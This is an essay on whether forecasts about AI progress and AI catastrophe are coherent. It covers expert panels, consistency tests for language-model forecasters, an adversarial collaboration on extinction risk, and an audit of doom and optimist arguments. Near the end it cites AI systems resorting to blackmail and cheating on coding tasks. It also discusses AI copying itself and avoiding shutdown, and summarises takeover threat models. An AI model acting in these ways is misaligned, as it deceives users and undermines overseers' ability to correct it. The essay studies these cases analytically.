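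The share of a panel that an expert expects to call progress rapid is different from the probability that a description of rapid progress comes true. Suppose one expert is certain that by 2030 AI will outperform every software engineer but write no great novels, and expects 23 per cent of the panel to call that rapid progress. Another thinks there is a 23 per cent chance that everything in the description comes true, in which case the whole panel would call it rapid. Both would answer 23 per cent, although only the first is sure what will happen. After readers objected, the institute rewrote the passage in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* to match the question. Anyone who had compared the old wording with an expert's probability for a particular event might have seen a contradiction that didn't exist.

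The panel's members also disagree a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports their estimates of the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it 81 per cent and another quarter only 30 per cent. The event is precise enough that different readings of the question can't explain much of this gap, so the experts do seem to have expected different futures. AI solved one of the problems in 2026.

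The panel has also underestimated progress on nearer-term tests. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 per cent of one recent set. The two forecasts were consistent with each other, since the later one was higher, but both were too low.

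In its eighth wave, the panel again answered a question from its first survey, in the summer of 2025, about AI's overall effect on society. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes this as the first such repeat. Repeating questions lets researchers check how people change their minds as well as what they believe at one time.

### Language models as forecasters

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on standard questions about world events. The best of these AI forecasters are usually specialised systems, and he puts ordinary chatbots only about six months behind. He describes questions about AI itself as the exception. Early in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Alexander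 adds that some experts don't think the run of such misses shows any special problem with forecasting AI.

AI models are convenient for studying coherence because researchers can ask them thousands of related questions, each in a separate conversation. A model can't remember its earlier answers and adjust later ones to fit. It also doesn't get tired, so fatigue can't explain any contradictions in its answers.

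In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built the first large test of this kind, when the best models were only beginning to rival human forecasters. They applied ten rules, including all five from the previous section's table, to models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama. To measure how badly a model broke a rule, they calculated how much a gambler could be certain of winning by betting against its forecasts. Suppose a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 per cent chance each of winning the same election. If it sold bets at those odds, a ticket that pays a dollar if the Democrats lose would cost 40 cents, and so would one that pays a dollar if the Republicans lose. At least one party must lose, so a gambler who buys both tickets spends 80 cents and gets back at least a dollar.

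Real markets move their prices as people bet, and the researchers allowed for this. For a claim with probability p and its denial with probability q, the guaranteed profit in their market is:

−2 × log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The result is zero when p and q add up to 1. For 50 and 60 per cent it is about 0.01, the threshold for failing a check. For 89 and 1 per cent it is about 0.057. Both pairs miss a total of 100 per cent by ten points, but the second scores more than five times as high because one of its numbers is close to zero. This makes the measure better than squared penalties at catching mistakes about rare events, such as extinction.

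Models that broke the rules less were more accurate about events that had since happened, on both of the researchers' sets of questions. The correlation was strongest for rules about conditional probabilities, where it was sometimes above 0.9, and weak for other rules. The comparison included weak and strong models, so general ability could explain much of the correlation. The researchers then built a forecaster that made a model's answers to related questions consistent before reporting one. It followed the rules they had tuned it on, but it did no better on the other rules, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

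### Asking which number is wrong

Two years later, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, made models' forecasts both more consistent and more accurate by using the models' explanations as well as their probabilities. GPT-5.1 searched the news before answering each question. For each question, another model wrote several related ones, such as its negation, a set of rival outcomes, and stricter or looser versions of the same event. GPT-5.1 answered them all separately and explained each answer. A smaller model, trained on earlier questions, then read all the probabilities and explanations together and revised each probability.

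They tested this on 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026. The table compares it with other ways of repairing the same forecasts.

| Method | Change in average squared penalty | Change in violations when probabilities should total 100% | Change in violations when one event includes another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model reads the numbers and explanations | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
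| Average of ten separate answers | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent numbers | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained language model | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The untrained model made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. Moving to the nearest coherent numbers helped only a little. The theorem in the previous section guarantees a lower total penalty over a set of related questions, but Yuan and colleagues scored only the original question in each set. A repair can make one answer worse while improving the total. When they left the explanations out of their own method, the gain in accuracy shrank from 9.3 to 2.7 per cent, so most of the benefit came from identifying which of the conflicting numbers had weaker reasons behind it. A human forecaster who finds a contradiction can also compare the reasons behind each number.

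Random variation in a model's answers to the same question accounts for a bit less than half of the violations. If it accounted for all of them, averaging ten answers would cut a squared violation by about 90 per cent, but the row for ten answers shows a cut of 42 per cent. The rest must come from something stable. Perhaps the model finds different news when the question changes slightly, or it doesn't use a single picture of the event to answer all the versions.

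Someone has to tell the method how the questions are related, and it handles only negations, sets of mutually exclusive outcomes, and cases where one event includes another. It can't yet check whether conditional forecasts are consistent with unconditional ones.

### Forecasts with an "if"

Many forecasts about AI risk depend on a condition, as when Carlsmith estimated each of his premises assuming that the earlier ones were true. Nobody yet knows how well language models handle such questions. Alexander says the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before he wrote and found they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, as though they didn't quite understand what a conditional question was. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. In November 2026 they thought models were still worse at this than the best superforecasters, but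 they wouldn't guess how the models compared with an average clever person. The institute was working on a new test.

Conditional forecasts are easy for people to misread too. Alexander's example is the question of whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes because a bad economy makes voters throw out the Republicans, even if a Democratic government does the economy no harm. Similarly, a pessimist might say, without contradiction, that a catastrophe is more likely if governments impose strict limits on AI and that governments should impose them. Governments may be most likely to act after an alarming accident, when the danger is already high, and the limits could still reduce it.

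A forecaster would have to hold everything else fixed to separate what a condition causes from what it is evidence of. Nobody can hold everything else fixed in the real world, but the institute is trying to do so in *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, as many times as they like, then compare the results with the models' predictions.

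## Testing whether an argument affects the forecast

A case can pass every check so far and still include arguments that don't affect its author's forecast. A pessimist may give five reasons for expecting a catastrophe, concede three of them in a debate, and state the same probability afterwards. Critics who refute such arguments are wasting their time, and a reader convinced by one is relying on a reason that never influenced the author's forecast.

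### Striking an argument out

The simplest test is to ask what the forecast would be without the argument. The forecaster in the takeoff example had credences of 0.4 in a fast takeoff, 0.5 in a slow one and 0.1 in no takeoff, which gave a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they learned that a fast takeoff was impossible, the other two credences would scale up to 0.83 and 0.17, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 0.83 × 0.1, or about 8 per cent.

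If the forecaster still says 17 per cent, something must have replaced the lost support. They might now think a slow takeoff has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, twice their earlier figure. They may have a good reason for the change, but they need to say what it is. The person in an earlier example who stays 86 per cent sure of safety after AI systems have learned to write working software also needs to give a reason.

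Giving up one argument for a premise usually changes the forecast less than ruling out the premise. If the forecaster has several reasons to expect a fast takeoff and gives up one, their credence in a fast takeoff might drop from 0.4 to 0.3. Their estimated chance of catastrophe would then fall from 17 to 15 per cent, so the argument matters, but not much.

The test can mislead when arguments overlap. In an earlier example, three routes to catastrophe all depended on one condition with a 10 per cent chance, and all three happened whenever it held. A pessimist who gave up any one route would still say 10 per cent, but one who gave up all three would say zero. So a reader should remove related arguments together as well as one at a time.

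### Asking beforehand what would change the forecast

People can explain almost anything after it happens, so it is better to ask in advance what evidence would raise their forecast and what would lower it. The rule for forecasts with and without a condition limits the answers they can give. If H is the claim and E the possible evidence, H can come true along with E or without it, so:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

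The person's present credence is therefore an average of the credences they would have after learning that E happened and after learning that it didn't, weighted by how likely each result is. An average can't be lower than both of the numbers that go into it, so if learning that E happened would raise the person's credence, learning that it didn't must lower it, unless they were already certain whether E would happen.

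Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and her forecast would rise to 28 per cent if that happened. If it didn't happen, her forecast would have to fall to 15.7 per cent, because the possible rise of 8 points multiplied by its 35 per cent chance must equal the possible fall of 4.3 points multiplied by its 65 per cent chance.

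Some people break this rule by counting every result as support for their view. A pessimist might say that an accident would show how dangerous AI is, and that a year without accidents would show that AI systems are biding their time. An optimist might say that passing a safety test shows that a system is safe, and that failing one shows that testers are catching the problems. Either result could raise a person's credence in their view, but both can't.

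The two results don't have to change the forecast by the same amount. Suppose a pessimist whose forecast is 20 per cent thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident this year, and would raise their forecast to 60 per cent if one happened. A year without an accident should lower their forecast only to 19.2 per cent. They are right to treat such a year as weak evidence, but they still have to count it.

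The rule also limits how open-minded a confident person can claim to be. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1 per cent chance can expect at most a 10 per cent chance of ever raising that to 1 per cent or higher, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent. Likewise, someone who is 95 per cent sure of catastrophe can expect at most a 10 per cent chance of ever dropping to 50 per cent or below.

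### Looking at past revisions

The same reasoning applies to everything a person might learn by next year. Someone who forecasts 20 per cent today should expect next year's forecast to average 20 per cent across all the news that might arrive. If they expect it to average 15, they have a reason to say 15 now. So a reader who can reliably predict which way a forecaster will change their forecast has probably found evidence that the forecaster is ignoring.

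Suppose a forecaster has raised their probability of human-level AI by 2035 every year for five years. If each revision was equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all five going the same way is 1 in 16. That is some evidence that the forecaster reacts too slowly to news, perhaps because they don't like to move far from their last published number. But among 16 careful forecasters, we would expect about one to have such a run by luck, and a critic can easily pick that one.

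Runs of revisions in the same direction can also happen when the revisions differ in size. Say a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance that AI causes a disaster within ten years, spread evenly over the years. After one quiet year this falls to 9.1 per cent, then to 8.2, then to 7.2. Even if the forecaster has the odds exactly right, they have a 91 per cent chance of lowering their figure nine times in a row. A small chance each year of jumping to 100 per cent balances these small drops, so the average revision should still be zero.

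Honest forecasters also move in one direction when the evidence keeps pointing the same way, but their steps should get smaller. Suppose a coin lands heads either three times in four or one time in four, and you don't know which. If you see three heads in a row, your credence that it favours heads should go from 50 per cent to 75, then 90, then 96. A forecaster who makes five large revisions in the same direction has been surprised five times, and could have asked why after the second or third.

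The rule applies to probabilities, not to the year by which someone gives even odds of human-level AI. A person who thinks it has a 7 per cent chance of arriving in any given year will always put even odds about ten years away. Their date will predictably slip by a year every year until AI arrives, without any mistake on their part.

### What happened when the two camps looked for cruxes together

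Superforecasters and experts were still far apart on AI after the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 persuasion tournament. In April and May 2023, the institute ran an *adversarial collaboration* between pessimists and optimists, in which people who disagree learn to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds.

The institute recruited 11 optimists, whom it called "skeptics", from tournament participants who had put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1 per cent. Nine were superforecasters. The 11 pessimists, whom it called "concerned", were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the median optimist spent 80 hours on the project and the median pessimist spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum.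 Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other camp to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median optimist's forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the median pessimist's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

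Six pessimists lowered their forecasts and none raised them. If the revisions were independent and equally likely to go either way, all six would go the same way only 1 time in 32. But three of the six gave the same explanation, that OpenAI had just released GPT-4 and governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than those three had expected. That explanation has little to do with the other camp's arguments, and it makes the six revisions closer to one independent observation than to six.

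The change also didn't match what pessimists had said would move them. Rosenberg and colleagues note that pessimists often expected their forecasts to change little if particular policies passed. The median pessimist gave a 21 per cent chance of catastrophe whether or not the American government required companies to test AI systems before deploying them. Yet one participant lowered their forecast from 60 to 30 per cent, partly because public attitudes had shifted. A shift in public attitudes isn't the same as one law, but the mismatch suggests that people can only roughly predict what will change their minds.

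The participants and researchers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all due to resolve by 2030. For each question, participants gave the chance that the event would happen and their forecast of catastrophe if it did. The researchers used the rule above to calculate the forecast of catastrophe if it didn't. The table shows the median answers to five questions.

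| Event by 2030 | Pessimists: chance it happens | Catastrophe if it does | Catastrophe if not | Optimists: chance it happens | Catastrophe if it does | Catastrophe if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
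| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| The American economy grows by 4% a year or more | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Some rows of medians seem to break the rule, even though the researchers' calculation guaranteed that no individual's numbers did. The optimists' median starting forecast, for example, was 0.10 per cent, but both of their median figures for a war were higher. This can happen because each median can come from a different person.

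Of the questions, the first would do the most to bring the camps' forecasts together if answered. Most participants had in mind tests by METR, then called ARC Evals, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The researchers give the example of two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake gave catastrophe a 0.20 per cent chance, which would become 0.22 per cent if testers found these abilities and 0.196 per cent if they didn't. Yael's 22.9 per cent would become 30.5 or 19.4 per cent. By the researchers' measure, knowing the answer would remove about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between them, or 5 per cent of the gap.

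Two people can both obey the rule and agree on a test, yet each expect the other's forecast to change more. Weighted by her own odds, Yael's forecasts after the test average 22.9 per cent, the same as her forecast now, so she expects no change on average. But Blake thinks the dangerous result is only about half as likely as she does (15 per cent against 31.5), so by his odds her forecast should drop by about 1.8 points on average.

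Some information would drive the camps further apart. A pessimist with the alias Riley put the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent, and would lower it to 15 if the safety researchers became less worried and raise it to 33.8 if they didn't. Claire, an optimist, put it at one in a billion and wouldn't change it in either case, so the gap between them would widen if the researchers didn't become less worried. Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each camp was whether people it already trusted would change their minds.

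The answers to six questions made no difference to the forecast of the median person in either camp. These included whether AI would speed up American economic growth, whether its risks would divide the two political parties, and whether AI would write successful apps and academic articles. An optimist called Flint gave a 75 per cent chance that a robot would be able to assemble a complicated model car by 2030, and a 1.1 per cent chance of catastrophe whether or not it could. Describing progress in robots would therefore not change Flint's forecast of catastrophe.

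A question may also have no effect on a forecast because it is badly worded. Both camps cared about whether AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and survival. But when the researchers asked whether four published papers would demonstrate this, neither camp's median forecast changed. One pessimist said such a demonstration wouldn't be very difficult to produce.

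Participants' answers could change a lot with more thought. The researchers asked what would happen to the risk if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the median pessimist said it would rise to 37 per cent. After about an hour on a similar question, the median pessimist said 17 per cent, below their starting estimate. One pessimist said 90 per cent and another 6. Such answers are some evidence of how a person reasons, but they are a weak basis for accusing anyone of bad faith in 2030.

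### Why the arguments changed so few minds

In a survey at the end, each camp listed much the same arguments for the other side as that side gave for itself, so misunderstanding alone doesn't explain their disagreement. Both camps also thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically important kinds of thinking by 2100. The median probability was 90 per cent among optimists and 88 per cent among pessimists.

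Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a similar deadlock over economic growth. Almost all economists expect AI to add less than 3 per cent a year to growth, while people in the AI industry expect much more, some as much as 30. The article's main evidence is the 2022 tournament, which involved superforecasters and experts rather than economists and technologists. The organisers rewarded participants for predicting the other group's forecasts, which gave them a reason to understand that group's best arguments.

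One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster's probability fell from 5 to 2.5 per cent while the median AI expert's stayed at 25, so the experts' figure went from five times the superforecasters' to ten times. In the adversarial collaboration, the median pessimist moved from 25 to 20 per cent, so Asterisk's claim that it also produced no convergence is slightly too strong.

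The article's explanation is that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people are right to stay close to their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of evidence mostly unrelated to AI. Its example is an economic model by Jones and Tonetti, which predicts that growth will rise above 20 per cent a year on some assumptions about AI and carry on as usual on others. A reader who didn't know which assumptions were right before seeing the model still doesn't know afterwards. The article acknowledges that calling an argument weak because it persuades nobody is circular, so it examines the arguments themselves.

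Bayes' rule shows how much starting beliefs matter. In the table, an optimist and a pessimist start from the collaboration's medians, see the same evidence and agree on its likelihood ratio.

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Optimist's credence in catastrophe | Pessimist's credence in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 0.1% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 40% |
| 10 | 1% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99.7% |
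| 100,000 | 99% | 99.997% |

When two people have different forecasts, an argument that makes catastrophe look twice as likely to both of them widens the gap in percentage points, even though they treat the argument identically. They come close to agreeing only if the evidence is overwhelming. In the collaboration, the median optimist would have gone from 0.1 to 1 per cent, a roughly tenfold increase, if the testers had found dangerous abilities. Hardly any of the other cruxes came close to that.

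*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann, which says that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they started from the same beliefs and each one's conclusion is common knowledge between them. The paper calls the assumption of identical starting beliefs problematic. Without that assumption, people who have the same facts and know each other's views could keep disagreeing even if all of them were rational. We would also expect them to keep disagreeing if some were defending a conclusion they wanted, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

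*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) attributes the differences between growth forecasts to three specific assumptions, each of which leads to predictions that people can already test. Koçak and colleagues likewise traced most clashes over existential risk to claims about causes and forecasts. These explanations can fit with the one about starting beliefs, since people probably base their assumptions about how fast companies will adopt AI on how fast they have seen companies adopt other things. But if the assumptions are testable, the deadlock may end sooner than the tournament suggests.

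The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree with technologists that an explosion in AI's abilities has already begun. They still expect economic growth of about 4 to 5 per cent a year over the next 10 to 15 years, because they think new abilities take a long and variable time to affect the economy. Evidence that AI is more capable won't be enough to end their disagreement with technologists, and someone who wants to change their forecast has to argue about the delay.

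Researchers in other fields report more change in beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34 per cent said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent said nobody had, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Scholars in these projects often run new studies together, whereas the AI forecasters mainly exchanged arguments about events decades away.

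### Experience that people can't itemise

These tests may be unfair to people whose judgement comes from long experience. A mechanic may be right that an engine is about to fail without being able to say which sounds led to that conclusion, and removing any one sound wouldn't change the verdict. Similarly, someone who has watched many technologies arrive late may doubt a forecast of rapid change because of hundreds of half-remembered cases. Dismissing that doubt because they can't list the cases would discard good evidence.

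Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, says that science, like a court, excludes some evidence that a perfectly rational person would use, and so reaches the truth more slowly than some individuals do. For example, Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, about 80 years before scientists agreed on it. In return, science establishes facts with such large likelihood ratios that people can accept them whatever they believed beforehand. It also protects against experts' biases and conflicts of interest, which nobody can check directly. Cotra worries that this caution could be fatal with AI, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it, but she thinks a consensus may still form in time.

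A forecaster can reasonably rely on experience but should say so. If their number rests on a feeling that such things take longer than people think, the six arguments they also gave are not why they believe it, and a critic shouldn't have to refute all six. A forecaster who relies on experience can still say what future evidence would change their forecast, without listing any past cases. The optimists in the collaboration were suspicious of theoretical arguments, but most could say how much a finding by METR would change their forecasts.

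How far to trust someone's experience depends on how they got it. The mechanic usually learns within days whether the engine failed. Nobody has had such feedback on forecasts for 2100, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well so far ahead. The two camps also drew on different histories. Optimists tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, and pessimists from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Other people can examine these histories as reasons, even if the forecasters can't say exactly how much weight each one has.

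Experience of this kind might justify one person being ten or even a hundred times more doubtful than another. It seems less likely to justify a forecast as low as Claire's one in a billion. Evidence a million times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one would raise her forecast only to about one in a thousand.

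## Checking the arguments about catastrophe on both sides

Critics of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, say that it will destroy the world. Its founders replied in November 2025 with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They complained that there is "no standard argument to respond to" and no text that unites people who work on AI safety. As the nearest thing to one, they chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had published two months earlier.

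Yudkowsky makes much the same complaint about optimists, so the two cases can go through the same checks.

### Pessimists and the missing standard argument

Barnett and Erdil suspect directional reasoning when people agree on a conclusion but not on why it is true. Erdil points out that economists who think tariffs usually do harm nearly all give the same reason, that countries gain by specialising and trading, while pessimists about AI give very different reasons. Yudkowsky expects training to produce systems that relentlessly pursue goals nobody intended. Alex Turner, who also works on AI safety, finds parts of the theory behind this implausible. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, thinks the big danger lies in designs that don't exist yet, not in today's language models.

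The blogger 1a3orn argues in *On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom* that having many arguments is not a merit in itself. A critic who refutes one pessimist's argument soon meets a different one from another pessimist. This would happen if the conclusion were true for several reasons, but also if the people who believe it were good at finding reasons.

Tariffs are an easier subject, though, because economists can study centuries of trade and nobody has ever studied a superhuman AI. Researchers in a young field often disagree about how something will happen before they can tell whether it will. A decade ago, people who expected human-level AI fairly soon disagreed about whether it would come from game-playing systems, a program that rewrote itself or larger neural networks. In 2009 Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, predicted a date for it that now looks good, although he didn't foresee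 which kind of network would get there. But it is easy to pick out a successful forecast afterwards. Researchers in the 1960s also agreed that human-level AI was coming soon, and they were wrong by decades.

A pessimist can also reply that a standard argument exists. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung concedes that most warnings came without a systematic argument and supplies one. The table compares Dung's argument with three other versions.

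| | Why people would build dangerous AI | Why it would have the wrong goals | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | Leaves this as an "if" | Nobody knows how to give a system a particular goal, and harmful goals are easy to find | Destroy humanity quickly or take control gradually |
| Carlsmith | Strong incentives | Safe systems are much harder to build than systems that only look attractive | Gain power until nearly everyone has lost theirs for good |
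| Dung | Incentives, and failure to coordinate | The technical problem is hard, and many groups will be building | Seek power, because power helps with most goals |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Leave this as an "if" | Training produces preferences that nobody can foresee | Kill everyone as a side effect |

These are versions of one argument. Their agreement is more specific than the idea that "something must be wrong", which Lewandowsky and colleagues thought was all that opponents of climate science had in common. The step in the third column is the weakest, because Turner, Byrnes and Yudkowsky disagree about it, and the shared outline doesn't make that step any more likely to be true.

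Some pessimists accept the conclusion without accepting the usual arguments for it. In *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, someone who has thought about the problem since 2008 calls the arguments on both sides bad, including the book's comparison with evolution, but still thinks the pessimists are probably right. This person may accept the outline of the pessimists' case and reject only the details. But we would also expect to see this if they had reached the conclusion before considering the arguments.

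The last reply is that several routes can lead to the same disaster. That can be coherent, as earlier sections showed, but the number of routes is weak evidence of how large the risk is.

Readers on an effective altruism forum argued about how much the Mechanize essay had refuted. One said it had attacked a weak version of the argument, because even an AI without alien preferences would be disastrous if it were superhuman and pursued anything short of what humanity collectively wants. Another answered that this was a different argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reject, but agreed that refuting their book doesn't refute every pessimist. Both points matter for the audit below, because any contradiction it finds counts only against the people who made the claims.

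### Optimists and their shifting descriptions

Yudkowsky accuses optimists of describing future AI so abstractly that its properties "waver around ambiguously and inconsistently" until they support the desired conclusion. He says that if people specified a design in full, they would see that whatever gives it a good property in one place gives it a bad one elsewhere.

Suppose an optimist, asked whether future AI will seek power, describes a tool that only answers questions. Asked what good AI will do, the same optimist describes a tireless scientist that runs its own laboratory and cures cancer. Perhaps one system could be both, but a scientist that plans its own work for months must do more than answer questions. The optimist should say which system the forecast is about.

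Yudkowsky goes further and claims that any consistent story about how AI works will be less hopeful than the loose one. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputes this, and some arithmetic helps to explain why. Half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd, so someone who treats these properties as independent will conclude that a quarter of numbers are both, when none are. Half are even and a quarter are divisible by 4, so the same mistake suggests that an eighth are both, when the real share is a quarter. Ignoring how properties are connected can therefore make a combination look too likely or too unlikely.

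The mistake does favour optimists when they are looking for a plan that has several good features at once, because it lets them count plans that can't exist. Shah denied that he was reasoning this way. He said that someone who freely combined the best features would put the chance of disaster near zero, and that his own estimate was far higher.

Optimists, like pessimists, have no standard argument. Some think it is easy to give AI good goals. Others think it is hard but believe people can monitor and restrain systems with bad goals. These views contradict each other, so an optimist can hold them only as alternatives. Most optimists expect people to build AI in successive versions, watch for faults and repair them. Barnett and colleagues point out that this process made cars, planes and electricity safer. They say OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without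 discovering a key solution to alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend. This argument also has a weak step, the assumption that the worst faults will show up while people can still repair them.

So if Erdil's test counts against pessimists, it counts against optimists too, but varied reasons are weak evidence about either camp.

Optimists have mixed reasons for their view, as the three popular arguments that Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed show. The first is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. The second is that the danger comes from human failings, such as malice and incompetence, and not from AI itself. The third is that people will have many opportunities to intervene before a catastrophe, which was roughly Eric Schmidt's point in 2016 about turning the computers off.

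Only the third argument is directly about whether a catastrophe will happen. The first could be right even if the chance of extinction were 10 per cent, because it is about where people should direct their attention. The second gives a different cause for a catastrophe but no reason to think one is less likely. The second also fits badly with the third, because it depends on people failing to use AI responsibly, while the third depends on people noticing the danger and stopping it. Both can be true, since careless users and alert regulators may be different people. But if a critic can show that the same optimist makes both arguments, that optimist has to explain why regulators would not have the same failings.

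Other sceptics attribute the warnings to the AI industry's interests. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the extinction story one that the AI industry has imposed. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, notes that people who say this disagree about the motive. Some say companies want their products to sound powerful, some that they want to distract people from present harms, and some that they want rules that shut out competitors. A company could have all three motives, so these explanations don't contradict each other, but they don't show that AI is safe. Someone who learns that companies would issue warnings whether or not they were true should return to the credence they had before the warnings.

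Alexander replies that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent researchers are just as worried. He cites AI Impacts' fourth survey, from 2024, in which more than half of 1,580 researchers put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 10 per cent or more.

### Three pairs from Yudkowsky and Soares

The following pairs of claims look contradictory at first sight. They aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often either camp contradicts itself. The first three pairs come from Yudkowsky and Soares's book and its online supplement, as Barnett and colleagues quote them, so the claims in each pair have the same authors and roughly the same date. The remaining checks are whether the claims have the same scope and whether the authors assert both.

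**Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour by AI systems as evidence for their theory but give good behaviour little weight.** They list cases in which AI systems misbehaved, such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say the list looks just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. But when an AI system says it is friendly, they call this "just not very much evidence about its internal state", because its developers trained it until it said so.

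Barnett and colleagues object that we could dismiss anyone's good behaviour this way. A co-worker who brings home-made biscuits to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes the second possibility seriously without specific evidence.

Whether Yudkowsky and Soares are being unfair depends on the likelihood ratios. A system is misaligned if its goals differ dangerously from the ones its makers intended, and aligned otherwise. Suppose that in a given test a misaligned system would behave badly 5 per cent of the time and an aligned one 1 per cent of the time, and that someone starts with a credence of 0.5 that the system is misaligned. If it behaves badly, the likelihood ratio is 5, so even odds become 5 to 1 and the credence rises to 0.83. If it behaves well, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or 0.96, and the credence falls only to 0.49. An unbiased person can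 therefore change their credence by 33 points after bad behaviour and by only one after good behaviour. The possible changes still average out to zero, as the evidence rule requires, because the person expected bad behaviour only 3 per cent of the time.

The asymmetry shrinks if the theory predicts bad behaviour more strongly. In this table an aligned system still misbehaves 1 per cent of the time.

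| Chance that a misaligned system misbehaves | Credence in misalignment after bad behaviour | Credence after good behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.09 |

A pessimist who uses two rows at once is incoherent. Someone might say that misbehaviour is exactly what the theory predicts, which suggests the bottom row, and then dismiss months of good behaviour as the top row allows. It is also incoherent to count bad behaviour as evidence of danger but good behaviour as no evidence at all, because if aligned and misaligned systems behave well equally often, they also behave badly equally often. Good and bad behaviour also can't both be signs of danger. Yudkowsky and Soares say "not very much evidence", so they are coherent on these quotations. But they give no numbers, so readers can't tell which row they mean.

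Evidence from good behaviour also adds up. If the results are independent, then with the figures in the top row, 39 good results cancel one bad result, and 100 good results with no bad ones cut the credence from 0.5 to 0.016. But if a misaligned chatbot would act friendly because its developers trained it to, it would do so in every conversation, and the hundredth friendly conversation would add almost no evidence to the first. The credence should be between 0.49, its value after one good result, and 0.016, depending on how far friendly conversations share one cause.

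The list of bad cases has a similar weakness, because researchers and journalists went looking for them. If they run 1,000 independent tests, they are almost certain to find at least one bad result whether or not the system is misaligned, so finding one is almost no evidence of misalignment. With 100 tests, the chance of finding at least one is 99 per cent for a misaligned system and 63 per cent for an aligned one, so finding one raises the credence in misalignment only from 0.5 to 0.61. The rate of misbehaviour across all the tests is much better evidence than a list of bad cases.

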